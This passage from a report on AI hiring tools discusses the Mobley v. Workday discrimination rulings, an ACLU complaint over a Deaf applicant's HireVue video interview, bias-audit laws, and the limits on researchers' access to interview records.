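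In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Lin reasoned that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday trained its systems on biased data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for reasons other than his qualifications.

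At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. The quick rejections are good evidence of automation, but a rule that rejected everyone without a certain degree would be just as fast. The pymetrics study makes it more believable that one vendor's software could reject the same person many times, but it can't show that Workday's did, or that race, age or disability was the reason.

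In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants join. Workday said the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence" (People of Color in Tech, 2026). In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allowed the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

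By then the case had four named plaintiffs, who also alleged sex discrimination. The order of 22 June 2026 decided which of their newer claims could continue. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the order from the point of view of lawyers who advise employers.

| Claim or theory | Decision on 22 June 2026 | Reason |
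|---|---|---|
| Discrimination under California law | Proceeds | The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters |
| Jill Hughes's disability claim, including the theory that software can infer illness from medical leave | Proceeds | The court had already given her permission to amend this claim |
| FaithLinh Rowe's claim of racial discrimination as an Asian American | Dismissed | She had not asked permission to add it |
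| Workday's liability as an employer that uses the tools on its own applicants | Struck out | The plaintiffs had no permission to add this theory |

None of these decisions settles whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The two claims that failed did so on procedural grounds, so their failure is not evidence that the software did not discriminate.

The ruling on California law could matter to vendors of AI interviewers. Lin held that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in a hiring decision, whether or not the employer is liable, and that applicants need not live in California. The disability theory is also relevant to interviews, where an applicant may have to explain an employment gap aloud.

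### A Deaf applicant's video interview

Workday's tools screen applications, but a March 2025 complaint concerns an interview. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) presents the allegations of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the financial-software company Intuit since 2019. According to HR Dive, the ACLU of Colorado filed the complaint with the state's civil-rights division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC).

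D.K. applied for promotion to a seasonal manager's job in 2024, with her manager's encouragement. Intuit required her to take a video interview on HireVue's platform. The interview had about a dozen questions, mostly about how she would handle problems with staff. The questions were recorded, so in this report's terms she faced a scripted agent with real stakes.

She asked Intuit for human captioning. Intuit told her the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes with difficult words. After rejecting her, Intuit sent feedback advising her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

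According to the complaint, D.K. may have misunderstood questions because of poor captions, and the system may have misinterpreted her answers because of her deaf accent. She had some reason to suspect the second problem, because earlier in her time at Intuit, software that checked whether employees followed a script had marked her down when it could not recognize all her words.

It is less certain whether AI scored her interview. The complaint describes what HireVue's platform can do, and D.K. inferred from the generic wording and return address of her feedback that the system had generated it. ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants* reports that Intuit denied the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue also disputed the complaint. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

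The recording could settle much of the dispute. If the platform did score her answers, rescoring them from a corrected transcript would show whether speech recognition errors had affected her score. The claim about captions doesn't depend on whether the scoring was biased, and it would need other evidence, such as the e-mails about her request and the settings available on the day.

### Laws that produce evidence

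New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish a summary of the results. The tests cover race and gender but not disability, so an audit under this law would not detect the kind of problem that D.K. alleges. Bommasani and colleagues note that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which lets some publish nothing.

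A published audit may contain little data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers another Harver product and uses the results of 285 applicants from April and May 2025. Only eight were men of two or more races. Six of them passed, which gave the group an impact ratio of 0.75, below the warning level of 0.8. One more pass would have raised the ratio to 0.875. The product passed the audit because BABL AI's criteria allow a ratio below 0.8 if the company explains it.

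Other laws focus on keeping records or managing risk. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which preserves evidence for lawsuits without making it public. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring impact assessments of high-risk AI, including hiring systems, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before any employer had to comply.

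The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the resulting duties would begin on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay them. Dates for such laws have changed often enough that employers would be safer checking the official text.

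In the United States, federal enforcement has moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under an earlier administration, argues for keeping the protection in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), and calls the Trump administration's policy an attack on a foundational civil-rights protection. An executive order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue. But they have to find the evidence themselves, whereas a federal agency can investigate on its own authority.

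### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose an AI interviewer gives deaf applicants lower scores than they deserve. An employer's records could show that deaf applicants advance less often only if the employer had recorded who was deaf, and even then the gap alone would not be enough to identify the cause. A paired audit could measure how much typical transcription errors lower a score, but not how many real applicants those errors had harmed.

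A court can examine one applicant's recording, transcript and score in detail, and can compel the employer to explain why it used the system. This may establish what happened to that applicant, but not how common it is. Plaintiffs are also not a random sample of applicants, because people who never learn that software assessed them are unlikely to sue. Cases that settle may leave no public findings.

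The methods could complement each other. If records showed a gap for one job, for example, a paired audit could use that job's actual questions to test possible causes. This requires access to both the system and its records, and researchers rarely have either.

### Why outsiders rarely see interview transcripts

Researchers can test a public language model by sending it prompts, but they usually can't use a commercial hiring tool without buying it, as Rishi Bommasani points out in the interview with Smith. Even a purchased copy would not include records of other employers' job interviews.

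*Mobley* shows that a court may not easily obtain the records either. The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026. The test results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to Workday's customers, and the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it on demand. Yet some outside companies that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

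The judge did order Workday to produce reports on the demographics of its own workforce. The reports may help show what the company knew about disparities, but they are a poor substitute for data on how the software scored applicants.

The ruling could discourage companies from being open about bias testing. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put lawyers in charge of this testing so that the results stay privileged. A company that follows this advice may test its interviewer thoroughly and fix what it finds, but outsiders will have no way to check.

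Interview transcripts are also harder to share than game scores. Pymetrics could replace each applicant's name with a number, but an interview may mention a former employer, an illness or a family problem, and a recording includes the applicant's voice. Removing these details protects the applicant but can remove what researchers need to study, such as an accent or a mention of a mosque.

The pymetrics agreement shows that a vendor can protect its interests without controlling the findings. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could ask for confidential information to be removed, but could not veto publication. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when their access ended on 31 December 2025. Other researchers therefore cannot repeat the analysis unless the company grants them access.

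Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data. They suggest that legislators consider a right of access for researchers, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act creates for very large online platforms. For AI interviews, such a right would need to cover the questions as well as the scores. Jabarian and Henkel obtained interview transcripts in the Philippines, which shows that a company can provide this material when it chooses to.
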